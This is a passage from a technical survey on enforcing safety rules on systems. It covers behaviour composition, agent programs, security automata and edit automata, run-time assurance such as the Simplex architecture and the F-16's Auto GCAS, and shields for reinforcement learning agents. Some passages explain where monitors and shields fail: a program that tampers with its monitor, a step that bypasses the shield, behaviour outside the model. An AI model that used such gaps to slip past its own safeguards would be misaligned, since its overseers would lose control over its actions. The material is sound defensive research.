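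According to De Giacomo and colleagues, earlier planning methods for web services searched for a way to carry out one desired process using the available services. Composition instead produces a new service that can handle every choice the user might make. This requirement is stronger, so a planner can sometimes arrange a particular job even when no composition of the whole target exists.

### When no exact composition exists

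A designer who learns only that no composition exists has little to work with. Supervisory control is more helpful because it can compute the largest achievable part of a specification. De Giacomo and colleagues asked whether something similar was possible for composition. In *Qualitative Approximate Behavior Composition*, Yadav and Sardina (2012) found that it was, in two forms.

One form compares controllers by the sequences of requests that they can serve. A controller is *maximal* if no other can serve all of its sequences and more. In Yadav and Sardina's example, a house has a game console, an audio device, a movie player and a lighting device, which together should act as a single entertainment system. A controller that sends every request to the lighting device can only switch on the lights. One that also uses the audio device can serve a longer sequence, so it is better. But even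 a maximal controller may become unable to serve the next request, and the user has no convenient way to know in advance which requests are safe.

The other form changes the target. Yadav and Sardina look for a new target that the original simulates, that the components can realise completely, and that is as close as possible to the original. The user can then rely on the components to serve every request the new target allows. In the house, the original target lets the user start a movie and decide later between a game and the radio. The components can support this choice only if the user makes it when requesting the movie, so the new target has two versions of the movie request, one for each continuation.

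Both targets allow the sequences *lights on, movie, game, stop* and *lights on, movie, radio, stop*. They differ only in when the user must choose, as the two parcel sorters differed in when the direction became fixed. Yadav and Sardina use simulation because comparing languages would not reveal this difference. They proved that the closest target is unique, in the sense that any two candidates simulate each other.

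For the printer without B2, the closest target allows one *print* and nothing after it, because B1 may then be unable to tidy. This device can do little, but the user learns its limits before using it.

If all the components are deterministic, supervisory control can compute the closest target. Felli and colleagues make the requests controllable, so that the supervisor can refuse those that no component could serve. This only determines which requests the new device will offer its users, and gives the supervisor no new power over the components. The method does not apply to nondeterministic components, because the supervisor could withdraw a request but could not choose an action's outcome.

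### Agent programs

Composition takes the components' automata as given. Related research starts from a program that specifies roughly what an agent should do and leaves some decisions open. Golog and its extension ConGolog are languages for such programs, based on the *situation calculus*, a logic for describing how actions change the world. A program can include instructions such as "do this or that" or "repeat this any number of times", and the agent must make these choices so that the program can finish.

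These choices are angelic, but in many domains the environment makes choices too. Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance (2023), in *Abstraction of Nondeterministic Situation Calculus Action Theories*, separate the two by splitting each action into the agent's part and the environment's reaction. In their example, an agent drives between towns and may get a flat tyre on any road. The short route passes through a town with no spare tyre, so a flat there would strand the agent. A longer route passes through three towns with spares. The short route is a *weak* plan, which succeeds if the environment cooperates, and the longer one is a *strong* plan, which succeeds however the environment reacts.

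Finding a strong plan in a detailed model can be difficult, so Banihashemi and colleagues relate the detailed model to a simpler one through a form of bisimulation. Each action in the simple model maps to a program that carries it out in the detailed one. They proved that a strong plan for the simple model can be refined into a strong plan for the detailed one, provided that the agent can always complete these programs, whether or not it controls their outcomes. This resembles hierarchical supervision, where decisions made on a small model must also be possible in the full plant.

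Most of this work assumes that the agent and the environment take turns. *LTLf Synthesis on First-Order Agent Programs in Nondeterministic Environments* (Hofmann and Claßen, 2024) drops that assumption. In its model, the environment can perform any number of actions before the agent's next one, much as a plant under supervisory control can produce several uncontrollable events in a row. For example, customers may order coffee at any time, even while a robot is serving someone else. The designer supplies a Golog program and a goal in LTLf, the temporal logic for finite runs. The algorithm looks for a policy that completes the program and meets the goal whatever the environment does.

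The logic can describe an unlimited number of objects, such as customers, so the program may have infinitely many possible situations. Hofmann and Claßen restrict the logic so that a finite game can represent all these situations, and then they solve the game. The restrictions limit how many variables a formula may use and forbid circular dependencies between the facts that determine an action's effects. In their experiments, the method handled domains with an unbounded number of objects.

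Both papers also require programs to be *situation-determined*, a condition that De Giacomo, Lespérance and Christian Muise introduced in 2012. A program meets this condition if the actions performed so far determine what remains of the program. "Grasp and then deliver, or grasp and then stop" violates it because after *grasp* it is unclear which branch the agent is in. Rewriting the program as "grasp, and then deliver or stop" removes the ambiguity and leaves the choice to the agent. Only choices that belong to the program can be rewritten this way, since no change to the program can stop a physical arm from jamming.

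## Enforcing rules on programs that cannot be analysed, 1998–2013

Supervisory control, reactive synthesis and behaviour composition all start from a model of the parts. A computer running a downloaded program usually has no such model, because the program is too large to analyse or its supplier keeps the source code secret. An enforcer can observe only the actions the program attempts, such as reading a file or sending a message, so it has to assume that any action may follow any other. It therefore cannot work out which situations lead to trouble later, or whether the program can still finish its task.

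### Monitors that can only halt a program

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider, who had defined liveness with Bowen Alpern in 1985, asked which rules a monitor can enforce on a running program. Such a monitor observes each step and terminates the program if the next step would break a rule. Firewalls and most access controls in operating systems work this way.

He described the rules with *security automata*. A security automaton changes state as the program runs, and if the current state has no transition for the program's next step, the monitor halts the program. In his main example, a program must not send messages after it has read a file, which keeps it from leaking a secret file over the network. The automaton for this rule has two states and starts in the first.

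| State | Read the file | Send a message | Any other step |
|---|---|---|---|
| not yet read | already read | not yet read | not yet read |
| already read | already read | halt | already read |

If a program sends a message, reads the file and tries to send another message, the monitor permits the first message and halts the program before the second, even if the second has nothing to do with the file. Whether information flows from the file to the message depends on what the program would have sent if the file had been different, and a monitor cannot determine this from a single run. The automaton therefore enforces a stricter rule than the user wants.

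Schneider proved that monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties. A monitor observes one run at a time, so it must accept or reject each run on its own. It cannot let an unacceptable run continue on the chance that later steps will put it right, because the program might stop before then. It must also reject every unacceptable run after a finite number of steps. Every unacceptable run therefore has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair, which is the definition of a safety property. A rule such as "every request eventually receives service" is not a safety property, and halting the program would leave pending requests unserved.

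Such a monitor also cannot enforce some safety properties. For example, it cannot enforce "nobody waits more than ten seconds for the resource", because time keeps passing after it stops the program. If the rule counts program steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it, since a halted program takes no more steps.

Instead of halting the program, the monitor can refuse the step and let the program try another. Many rules for an agent's tool calls work this way. Schneider found that this option does not enlarge the set of enforceable rules. Several monitors can run side by side, and together they enforce all their rules. Supervisors combined this way may block each other, but that is not a failure for these monitors, which do not guarantee that the program will finish.

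In practice, the result holds only if the program cannot tamper with the monitor and the monitor observes every relevant step. In the file example, someone has to find every way the program could send a message, including obscure ones.

### Suppressing and inserting actions

Many real monitors do more than halt programs. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, treated a monitor as a device that turns the sequence of actions a program attempts into the sequence that the outside world observes. They required two things of it. *Soundness* means that the output always obeys the rule. *Transparency* means that the monitor does not change the effect of a run that already obeys the rule. In the strictest version, a monitor enforces a rule P if, for every input σ, it produces an output τ such that

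P(τ) holds, and if P(σ) holds, then τ = σ.

Soundness alone is easy, since a monitor that stops every program immediately is sound for any rule that permits doing nothing. Monitors that can only halt a program can meet both requirements for exactly those safety properties that permit doing nothing and for which a computer can decide whether any finite run is acceptable.

An *edit automaton* can also suppress an action the program attempts or insert one it did not attempt. It can therefore store attempted actions in a buffer, signalling to the program that each has succeeded, and release them once they form an acceptable run.

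A rule might require a program that does anything to eventually perform an audit. A monitor that can hold back actions can enforce this. If the program attempts *read*, *write* and *audit*, the monitor outputs nothing until the *audit*, then outputs all three. If the audit never comes, it outputs nothing, which the rule allows. A monitor that can only halt the program has no good response to the first *read*. If it lets the *read* through, the audit may never follow, and if it halts the program, it may cut short a run that would have included the audit.

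Ligatti and colleagues call the rules that buffering can enforce *infinite renewal properties*. An infinite run satisfies such a property exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings do. The rule that a run must contain an audit qualifies, because every beginning that includes the audit is acceptable. Rules that require a program to complete one transaction after another also qualify, since the run is acceptable at the end of each transaction. The class includes every safety property, some liveness properties and some properties that are neither. Under the strict definition, edit automata cannot enforce any other property, except in a corner case where the monitor can compute the only acceptable continuation.

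For example, these monitors cannot enforce the rule that a program must eventually close every file it opens. A program might open file 1, open file 2, close file 1, open file 3, close file 2, and so on forever. It closes every file, but some file is open at every point after the first step. The monitor would therefore never release its buffer, and would suppress a run that obeys the rule.

Buffering is often unrealistic because the monitor has to let the program continue as if a withheld action had happened. If a program sends an email and waits for the reply, the monitor cannot hold the email back until it sees what the program does with the reply. Some actions have a different effect if they happen later, and a monitor may be unable to insert others because it lacks a secret key. Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge these limits. In 2010, Ligatti and Srikar Reddy proposed a model in which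 the monitor receives requests from the program, may consult the system that carries them out, and returns results.

### Actions that a monitor can see but not prevent

Schneider's clock example showed that a monitor may observe an event it cannot stop. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, conference paper 2012, journal version 2013) built this distinction into the theory by dividing actions into those a monitor can prevent and those it can only observe. The second kind are uncontrollable events in Ramadge and Wonham's sense.

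Basin and colleagues compare two rules, using a *tick* event to mark each unit of time. The first forbids logging in for three time units after a failure. The monitor cannot prevent failures or ticks, but it can enforce this rule by refusing logins until enough ticks have passed. The second rule requires a delivery within three time units of each request. After a request and three ticks, the run is still acceptable because the delivery may come next. A fourth tick before the delivery would violate the rule, and the monitor cannot prevent that tick, so it cannot enforce the rule.

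Their condition requires every violating run to have a finite beginning that ends in a preventable action and that no continuation can repair. They prove that this implies the controllability condition of supervisory control, where K̄ is the set of finite beginnings of acceptable runs, L is the set of finite runs that can occur, and Σu is the set of actions that the monitor can only observe. Conversely, any ordinary safety property that is controllable in this sense meets their condition. A rule is therefore enforceable if it is a controllable safety property, it permits doing nothing, and a computer can decide which finite runs belong to K̄. In Schneider's basic setting, the monitor can prevent every action, so Σu is empty and every rule is controllable. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), a formal account of safeguards for AI systems, uses the same condition for safeguards that can suppress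 only the events a system controls.

Researchers in the two fields respond differently when the condition fails. Basin and colleagues ask whether a monitor can enforce the rule exactly as written, and no monitor can do this for the delivery deadline. A supervisory control theorist would look for the largest controllable part of the rule. Since a supervisor cannot force a delivery, it would have to refuse every request. This is sound but not transparent, because it also prevents requests that would have led to a delivery on time.

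If a deterministic finite automaton describes the rule, the condition is easy to check by looking for a point at which an unpreventable action leads out of K̄. The problem is PSPACE-complete for nondeterministic automata and for LTL formulas. For formulas with time limits it is EXPSPACE-complete, so an algorithm may need memory exponential in the length of the formula. If the rule is enforceable, the monitor can track the set of states that the automaton might be in, much like the state estimate of a supervisor with hidden events. It drops states from which no acceptable run continues, and halts the program when a preventable action would leave the set empty.

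### Replacing the controller instead of halting it

Halting is a poor response for an aircraft in flight, so control engineers developed monitors that hand control to another controller instead. Crenshaw (2008) traces the idea to Lui Sha's 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, which describes the *Simplex architecture*. A complex, high-performance controller normally runs the system, and a switch transfers control to a simpler, verified baseline controller when safety is at risk. A set of Purdue University slides on Sha's paper, also titled *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, gives the example of the Boeing 777, whose flight control software has a sophisticated new primary controller and a secondary one based on the older 747.

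*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses the name *run-time assurance* for the wider family of methods that replace or modify unsafe commands while a system runs. These methods are appealing partly because the proof of safety does not depend on the primary controller, so engineers can make that controller more complex or replace it without repeating the proof. Testing the controller thoroughly enough would often be impossible, because commercial aviation sets failure limits as low as one in a billion flight hours.

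The switch has to act before the system breaks the safety rule. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish the *constraint set*, the states that currently satisfy the rule, from the *safe set*, the states from which the system can keep satisfying it. A car two feet from a wall and heading towards it at 100 miles per hour is in the constraint set because it has not hit anything yet, but it is outside the safe set because it can no longer avoid the crash. The largest possible safe set is the continuous counterpart of the winning region in a safety game. The safe set may be smaller with a particular baseline controller. For example, a baseline that can only brake cannot save a car that could still avoid the wall by steering.

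In the original architecture, the baseline and the switch must both be trustworthy. Mehmood and colleagues (2021) relax this requirement for the baseline. In their version, the baseline supplies a sequence of commands in advance, which the switch checks and stores as a fallback. These run-time checks replace the proof that the baseline is always correct.

### A braking example

Suppose a car is driving straight towards a wall at speed v and is a distance d away. The baseline controller brakes with a deceleration of at least b, so the car stops within a distance of v²/(2b). The untrusted controller can accelerate by at most a. The monitor checks the car at regular intervals, and its decisions take a moment to reach the brakes. Let T be the time from one check until a decision made at the next check takes effect.

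At each check, the monitor leaves the untrusted controller in charge only if

d > vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b).

The first two terms are the distance the car covers in time T under full acceleration, and the last is the braking distance from the speed it then reaches. If a check succeeds, the car can still stop when the next decision takes effect, whatever the untrusted controller does until then. If the next check fails, the monitor brakes, and the previous successful check guarantees that there is room to stop. The car must satisfy the condition when it sets off.

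With v = 20 m/s, b = 5 m/s², a = 2 m/s² and T = 0.5 s, the car may travel 10.25 m and reach 21 m/s before it brakes, and it then needs another 44.1 m to stop. The monitor must intervene unless the wall is more than 54.35 m away. A monitor that used only the braking distance from the current speed would accept any distance above 40 m. In the worst case, the car would start to brake about 30 m from the wall and hit it at about 12 m/s.

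The guarantee also depends on b. If a wet road reduces the deceleration to 4 m/s², a car using the threshold of 54.35 m can hit the wall at about 9 m/s. The correct threshold for that road is 65.4 m.

These margins can make the monitor take over unnecessarily. An untrusted controller that was going to start braking 45 m from the wall would have stopped in time, but the monitor takes over earlier because it cannot predict when the controller will brake. Shortening T to 0.1 s reduces the threshold on a dry road to 42.8 m, so a faster monitor interferes less.

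A car that stops in front of a wall is safe but does not reach its destination. According to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), earlier work on run-time assurance for vehicles mainly concerned collisions, road boundaries and single manoeuvres. The framework also checks whether the vehicle could still complete its mission after a command, given the checkpoints and budget that remain and the areas it must avoid. This is close to the nonblocking requirement in supervisory control.

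### Run-time assurance in aviation

The best-documented system in service is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, on the American F-16 fighter. The pilot is the primary controller. Auto GCAS compares the aircraft's projected path with a digital map of the terrain, and if a collision is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. Hobbs and colleagues describe a case from May 2016 in which a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

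The U.S. Air Force reports that testing ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which developed the system with Lockheed Martin, says it entered service on F-16s in 2014 and on the F-35 in 2019. A later count in AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. The same page attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to flying into the ground and claims the system can prevent 98% of these.

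The 2016 rescue is strong evidence that the system can work when the primary controller has failed completely. The 98% figure is weaker evidence because it is the developer's own claim. The 1,670 successful recoveries in testing, if treated as independent trials, are still compatible at the 95% level with a failure rate of up to about one in 560.

*Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), from the standards organisation ASTM International, sets out a general design for unmanned aircraft. ASTM first approved the standard in 2017 and lists the 2021 edition as active. Any function that has not gone through the accepted design checks, such as a machine-learning autopilot, counts as a *complex function*. The designer surrounds it with a component that validates incoming data, a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions. These parts must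 meet the level of assurance that a safety assessment requires. A human may serve as the complex function, as in Auto GCAS, or as a recovery function.

The standard separates the limits the aircraft must never exceed from the *trigger threshold* at which the monitor intervenes. In the braking example, the limit is the wall and the threshold is 54.35 m at 20 m/s. The designer must also determine the system's *coverage*, the operating conditions in which both the monitor and a recovery function work. A system designed to brake at 5 m/s² would have to exclude wet roads from its coverage.

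## Shields for reinforcement learning, 2015–2018

The braking monitor relied on a formula that an engineer had to work out by hand. In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) showed how to automatically compute an enforcer, which they called a shield, from a few safety properties. They designed it for hardware circuits, which must produce an output at every clock tick, so the shield has to pass on or replace each output at once. It cannot halt the circuit, as Schneider's monitors do with programs, or hold outputs back until the outcome is clear, as an edit automaton does.

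Bloem and colleagues set two requirements for a shield. *Correctness* means that the circuit and shield together satisfy the properties whatever the circuit does. *Minimum interference* means that the shield changes an output only when necessary, and as little as possible. Minimum interference matters because a circuit usually has many useful features that the listed properties don't cover. For example, a traffic-light controller may keep queues short at rush hour, while the properties only rule out dangerous combinations of lights. The synthesis needs no model of the circuit, so it also works for circuits that nobody can analyse.

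### Handing control back within k steps

In their main example, a highway crosses a farm road. The lights must never be green for both roads, both must be red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must be red for at least one step before green passes from one road to the other. Suppose the farm road has green and a faulty controller switches straight to green for the highway. The shield could keep the farm road green or turn both lights red. If it keeps the farm road green, the controller's next output, green for the highway, is also illegal, and the shield must intervene again. After a step with both lights red, that output is legal and the shield can pass it on.

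A shield is *k-stabilising* if it deviates from the circuit for at most k consecutive steps once an output has made a violation unavoidable for some future inputs, counting the step of that output. Turning both lights red is the 1-stabilising response. If the circuit commits a second violation before the k steps are over, the shield enters a fail-safe mode, in which it still enforces the properties but no longer limits how long it deviates. Bloem and colleagues justify this by assuming that violations are rare. A 1-stabilising shield never needs the fail-safe mode, because it recovers within a single step.

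After an illegal output, the shield cannot determine which legal output the circuit should have given, so it tracks every state that a legal output could have led to and discards states as later outputs rule them out. A supervisor that cannot observe some events keeps a similar state estimate. The shield counts a second violation only if a new output is illegal from all the remaining states.

The algorithm builds a safety game from the properties, a monitor that tracks these sets of states and counts down from k, and a monitor that records whether the shield changed the last output. It starts with k = 1 and raises k until it finds a winning strategy. For properties whose combined automaton has n states, the running time grows at most in proportion to k² · 4ⁿ · n². The exponential factor comes from tracking sets of states.

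For some specifications, no k is large enough. Suppose a circuit must either output A forever or output B forever, and its first output is C. Whichever of A or B the shield substitutes for C, the circuit may output the other from then on, and the shield then has to override it forever because of a single fault. Bloem and colleagues describe a second game that determines whether any finite k exists. In this game, recovery must end infinitely often.

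Their prototype produced the traffic-light shield in a fraction of a second, and the shield corrected both bugs they had planted in a controller. They also tried nine sets of properties for an arbiter of the AMBA bus, which connects components on a chip. Six took between 0.1 and 242 seconds, and three were unfinished after an hour. The largest set that succeeded had only 18 states, so the method suits a short list of critical properties. According to *Specification and Optimal Reactive Synthesis of Run-time Enforcement Shields* (2019), Wu and colleagues objected that k-stabilising shields, which assume that faults are rare, handle bursts of errors badly, and they proposed a shield that minimises its deviation at each step.

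### From circuits to learners

Unlike a circuit, a learning agent may adapt to a shield's corrections. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced shielding for learned agents by adapting shields to reinforcement learning, where trial and error may cause harm. A shorter conference version appeared in 2018. Later researchers relaxed the method's assumptions, for example by inferring the model of the environment while the agent runs, as in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022).

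The synthesis has two inputs. One is a safety specification, given as an automaton whose error state the system must never enter. The other is an *abstraction*, a finite automaton that describes how the environment may respond to actions. The environment is a Markov decision process, possibly with infinitely many states and unknown probabilities. The abstraction omits the probabilities and details irrelevant to safety, but it must permit every sequence of observations the real environment can produce.

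The product of the two automata is a safety game. The environment chooses an observation l, the agent chooses an action a, and δ(g, l, a) is the state that follows g. If W is the game's winning region, the safe actions are

safe(g, l) = the actions a for which δ(g, l, a) is in W.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shield built from these sets is correct and interferes as little as possible. It is maximally permissive for the abstraction because it forbids an action only if, in some environment that fits the abstraction, that action would lead to a violation of the specification with positive probability, whatever the agent did next. It may still forbid actions that are harmless in the real environment.

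### The water tank

The worked example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Water flows out at 0 to 1 litre per second. When the inlet valve is open, water flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and after each switch the valve must keep its new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The energy needed for heating depends on the water level in a way that nobody knows in advance, so an agent has to learn when to open the valve.

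The specification automaton has six states, which record whether the valve is open or closed and whether it switched one second ago, two seconds ago or earlier. It also treats a level below 1 litre or above 99 as an error. The abstraction has 100 states, one for each litre. The game has 6 × 100 + 2 = 602 states, where the extra two are an error state and a state for behaviour that the abstraction rules out.

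Suppose the valve has been open for a while, the level is 3.5 litres and the agent tries to close it. The valve would then have to stay closed for three seconds, during which the tank might lose 3 litres and fall to 0.5. The shield has to allow for every outflow in the abstraction, so it keeps the valve open, even though the level might stay the same if nobody draws water. It permits closing only at 4 litres or more, because 4 − 3 = 1. Similarly, once opened, the valve has to stay open for three seconds, with an inflow of up to 2 litres per second and possibly no outflow. The shield therefore forbids opening it above 93 litres, because 93 + 6 = 99.

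The shield is slightly too cautious at 3.5 litres, since a tank holding 0.5 litres is not empty. The automaton's one-litre margin causes this. A finer model would give the agent slightly more freedom but make the game larger.

### Offering safe actions or replacing unsafe ones

A *preemptive* shield gives the agent the list of safe actions before each choice, and the agent picks one. For the learning algorithm, this is an ordinary problem with fewer actions in some states, so it updates its estimates as usual and never has to evaluate an unsafe action. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a tool that still uses this method, marking each action as safe or unsafe at every training step.

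A *post-posed* shield acts after the agent has chosen an action. It passes on safe actions and replaces unsafe ones with safe ones. The shield also works with an agent that has finished learning and follows a fixed policy, and the agent needs no information about the shield. If several replacements are safe, the basic construction uses one fixed arbitrarily in advance, which may be poor for the task. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore let the agent submit a ranking of actions. The shield executes the first safe action in the ranking and selects another safe action only if no ranked action is safe.

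Replacement raises a problem for learning. Suppose the tank holds 95 litres, the agent proposes *open*, and the shield executes *close*, which earns a reward of 2. The agent credits *close* with 2, but it also needs a value for *open*, which it chose and never tried. Alshiekh and colleagues give two options:

- The agent records a penalty for *open*. It can then learn to avoid the action without ever overfilling a tank, but nothing guarantees that unsafe actions disappear from its final policy.
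- The agent credits *open* with the same reward of 2. It then has no reason to prefer *close* and may go on proposing *open* forever, which is harmless as long as the shield replaces it.

With either option, the shield has to stay in place after training. Ranking actions also lets the agent learn about several of them in one step. If a robot ranks three moves and all of them lead into obstacles, it can update its estimates for those three and for the move the shield executed instead.

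### When learning still converges

Some learning algorithms are proven to converge, given enough experience, to an optimal policy in any Markov decision process. Alshiekh and colleagues preserve this guarantee by treating the environment and the shield together as a new Markov decision process, in which each state pairs an environment state with a shield state. The algorithms therefore converge in this process too. The resulting policy is optimal among those the shield permits, so it may receive less reward than an unsafe policy would.

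The agent must observe the shield's state as well as the environment's, unless the current observation already determines everything the shield tracks. If the agent in the tank example sees only that the level is 50 litres, *close* sometimes closes the valve and sometimes does nothing, depending on whether the valve opened a second ago. The result depends on the past, so the agent no longer faces a Markov decision process in the states it can see. An agent that knows nothing about its shield is still safe, but the convergence argument may not apply to it.

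A post-posed shield must also choose its replacements consistently. When a ranking contains no safe action, the shield may choose one at random, but the probabilities for a given state and ranking must not change over time. The argument shows only that an existing convergence proof still holds with the shield, and agents that use deep neural networks, like the one in the driving experiment below, generally have no such proof.

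### The experiments

The extended version reports five experiments. The conference version replaces one of them, the Atari game Seaquest, with a maze modelled on Pacman. The two grid experiments and the water tank experiment use tabular learning, which stores a separate estimate for each state and action. The reported times for computing a shield range from less than a second to just under seven seconds.

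| Task | Safety rule | Without a shield | With a shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robot visits coloured regions of a 9 × 9 grid in a set order | No crashes, and in the extended version no more than two consecutive steps on a bomb | Incurred penalties for violations; a larger penalty kept it from reaching the best score | No violations, and faster learning |
| The same task on a 15 × 9 grid with a moving opponent | No crashes into walls or the opponent | Learned less well | Found the best path only with a ranking of three actions and no penalty |
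| A car drives clockwise around a block | No crashes into walls | Still crashed at the end of training | Never crashed, and learned faster |
| Water tank | The limits and three-second rule above | Reached an optimal policy | Reached an optimal policy much sooner |
| Seaquest: a submarine collects divers | Surface before oxygen runs out, but not with plenty of oxygen and no divers | Same performance as with a shield | No violations |
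| Pacman: visit every field of an 18 × 5 maze | No collision with the ghost | Learned less well | Cleared the maze from the first episode |

In the 15 × 9 grid, agents settled on a longer path than necessary if they were penalised for corrected actions or proposed only one action at a time. These results support letting the agent keep proposing unsafe actions, which makes it more dependent on the shield.

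A shield may need to observe very little, as the car example shows. The agent sees the car's position and heading, while the shield sees only which sides of the car have a wall less than 60 pixels away. The car moves 3 pixels and can turn by up to 7.5 degrees per step, so its tightest circle has a radius of about 23 pixels. A warning at 60 pixels therefore leaves it room to turn away from a wall.

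Part of the improvement in reward comes from how the tasks are scored. In the grids, the car task and Pacman, violations reduce the agent's reward, and the shield prevents them. The results are more informative for the water tank, where the shielded agent learned faster, and for Seaquest, where the shield made the agent safe without raising its score. The conference version, which leaves out Seaquest, states that shields improved learning in every experiment, whereas the extended version claims only that shielded agents did at least as well. None of the experiments tested the guarantee very hard. The grid shields used exact models of the environment, and in Seaquest the shield read oxygen and depth from the simulator while the agent saw only the screen. A real submarine would need reliable sensors to get the same information.

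Carl Hildebrandt reproduced the driving experiment for a machine-learning course at the University of Virginia. In slides that share the paper's title, Hildebrandt (2019) places his reward curves next to the originals and reports no discrepancy, but he gives no numerical comparison, so the reproduction is only modest support for that experiment. He also found a security issue in the published code, which the developers fixed. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Shielding for Autonomous Vehicles*, a thesis from Delft, provides further evidence from a related task, in which a deep-learning agent surrounded by two shields had to drive straight and avoid other vehicles. The agent had no collisions during or after training, and it drove at least about as efficiently as an unshielded agent.

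### Testing the guarantee

The proof holds only if the abstraction covers everything the environment can do. If a pressure surge lets 3 litres per second into the tank, a valve that the shield allowed to open at 93 litres can bring the level to 102. The game counts any behaviour outside the abstraction as a win for the shield, because otherwise an environment free to do anything could defeat every shield. After such behaviour, every action counts as safe and the shield stops restricting the agent, so protection in that situation requires a separate fallback.

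The system must also start inside the winning region. Suppose the shield takes over a tank with 2.5 litres in it one second after somebody has closed the valve. The valve must stay closed for two more seconds, and the level may fall to 0.5 litres in that time, so no action is safe. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states the same condition for a shield that replaces actions. The designer can check this condition before switching the system on, because the algorithm computes the winning region in advance.

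The shield has to act at every step. If the tank holds 95 litres and one *open* command bypasses the shield, the valve must stay open for three seconds and the tank may reach 101 litres. The shield cannot correct this later, because closing the valve early would break the wear rule.

### Removing the shield after training

An agent trained behind a shield sees few or no disasters, so it may not learn to avoid them. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested this in a two-player version of the game Snake, using a probabilistic shield. Agents earned 10 points for each apple and 100 for a win, and lost 100 for a defeat. These rewards encouraged them to take risks to cut off the other snake. Some agents also lost 100 points whenever the shield blocked an action. After training, each agent played 1,000 games with a shield and 1,000 without. All the agents did about equally well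 with the shield, but without it, the agent trained without a shield did better than every agent trained with one, including those penalised for blocked actions.

In the Delft thesis, the agents did learn not to propose unsafe actions. The results may conflict because the thesis used simple driving tasks, whereas the snake's rewards drew it towards danger. Even the favourable result applies only to the particular agents observed, and it does not replace the guarantee that the shield provided.

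Engineers may still want to remove a shield, since an agent without one is simpler to run and may be simpler to analyse. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) reports that an agent relies too heavily on its shield to cope if the shield is suddenly removed. It proposes applying the shield with a probability that gradually falls, so that the agent begins to experience the penalties for unsafe actions. The agent then learns from real violations, which is acceptable in a simulator but defeats the purpose of shielding a physical machine.

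*Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) compared training agents behind a shield with adding the shield after training, and found no unsafe runs in its tests of either method. Agents trained behind the shield learned a nearly optimal way of working within its limits. Agents that received it afterwards sometimes followed strategies that conflicted with it, so its corrections could harm their performance more.

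## Shields for chance, hidden states and continuous motion, 2020–2026

The water-tank shield assumed a finite model of everything the tank could do, an exact reading of the water level, and a single agent. It also treated unlikely events the same as likely ones. Few robots or vehicles fit these assumptions. For example, enough gusts of wind in a row can push almost any drone into a wall, so a shield that forbade every action with some chance of a crash would keep the drone on the ground. Later researchers relaxed the assumptions, usually one at a time, but the resulting shields gave weaker guarantees or were harder to compute.

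### Accepting a small risk

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, proposed blocking only actions that are much riskier than the safest one available. A conference version, *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*, followed in 2020. Computing the shield requires a Markov decision process with known probabilities. For each action, an algorithm computes the probability of staying safe if the agent takes that action and then acts as safely as possible.

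Suppose that three actions have survival probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.60, and that the shield permits any action whose survival probability is at least 0.9 times the highest. The cut-off is 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891, so the shield blocks only the third action.

Jansen and colleagues' own definition applies the fraction to the probability of a violation instead. If val(a) is the lowest achievable probability of a violation after action a, the shield permits a when

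δ · val(a) ≤ the smallest val of any available action.

The three actions above have violation probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.40. With δ = 0.9, the shield permits a risk of at most about 0.011, so it blocks the second action as well as the third. It would permit the second only if δ were 0.2 or less. If some action carries no risk, the rule blocks every action that carries any, unless δ is zero. Both rules always permit the safest action, so the agent always has an action it can take.

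Jansen and colleagues tested their shield on Pac-Man, a game in which the player collects dots in a maze and avoids ghosts. A full model of one maze has about 10⁵⁰ states, mainly because each dot may be present or eaten. Leaving out the dots, which affect the score but not the danger, reduces this to about 10¹² states. The shield covered only the next ten steps, so the program could analyse each situation separately and ignore distant ghosts. The researchers estimated the probability of each turn by counting how often the ghosts took it in small mazes. The table gives averages over 300 training games.

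| Maze | Ghosts | Time to compute the shield | Score without and with the shield | Games won without and with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 10 minutes | −360 and 535 | 4% and 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 18 minutes | −196 and 254 | 4% and 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 61 minutes | −221 and −41 | 1% and 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 5.5 hours | −129 and 340 | none in either case |

The player loses 500 points when caught, so much of the gain in score comes directly from avoiding capture. The shield did little to help the player win against three or four ghosts, because they could surround the player over more than ten steps. To save time, the program computed the risk from each ghost separately and combined the results as if they were independent. This can understate the danger, since a player may be able to escape either of two ghosts alone but not both together.

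In a second experiment, a forklift had to deliver packages in a warehouse without hitting other vehicles. Shielding its decisions at the two crossings nearest the exit raised its success rate from 16% to 31%, and shielding eight crossings raised it to 71%. Shielding more than eight made little further difference.

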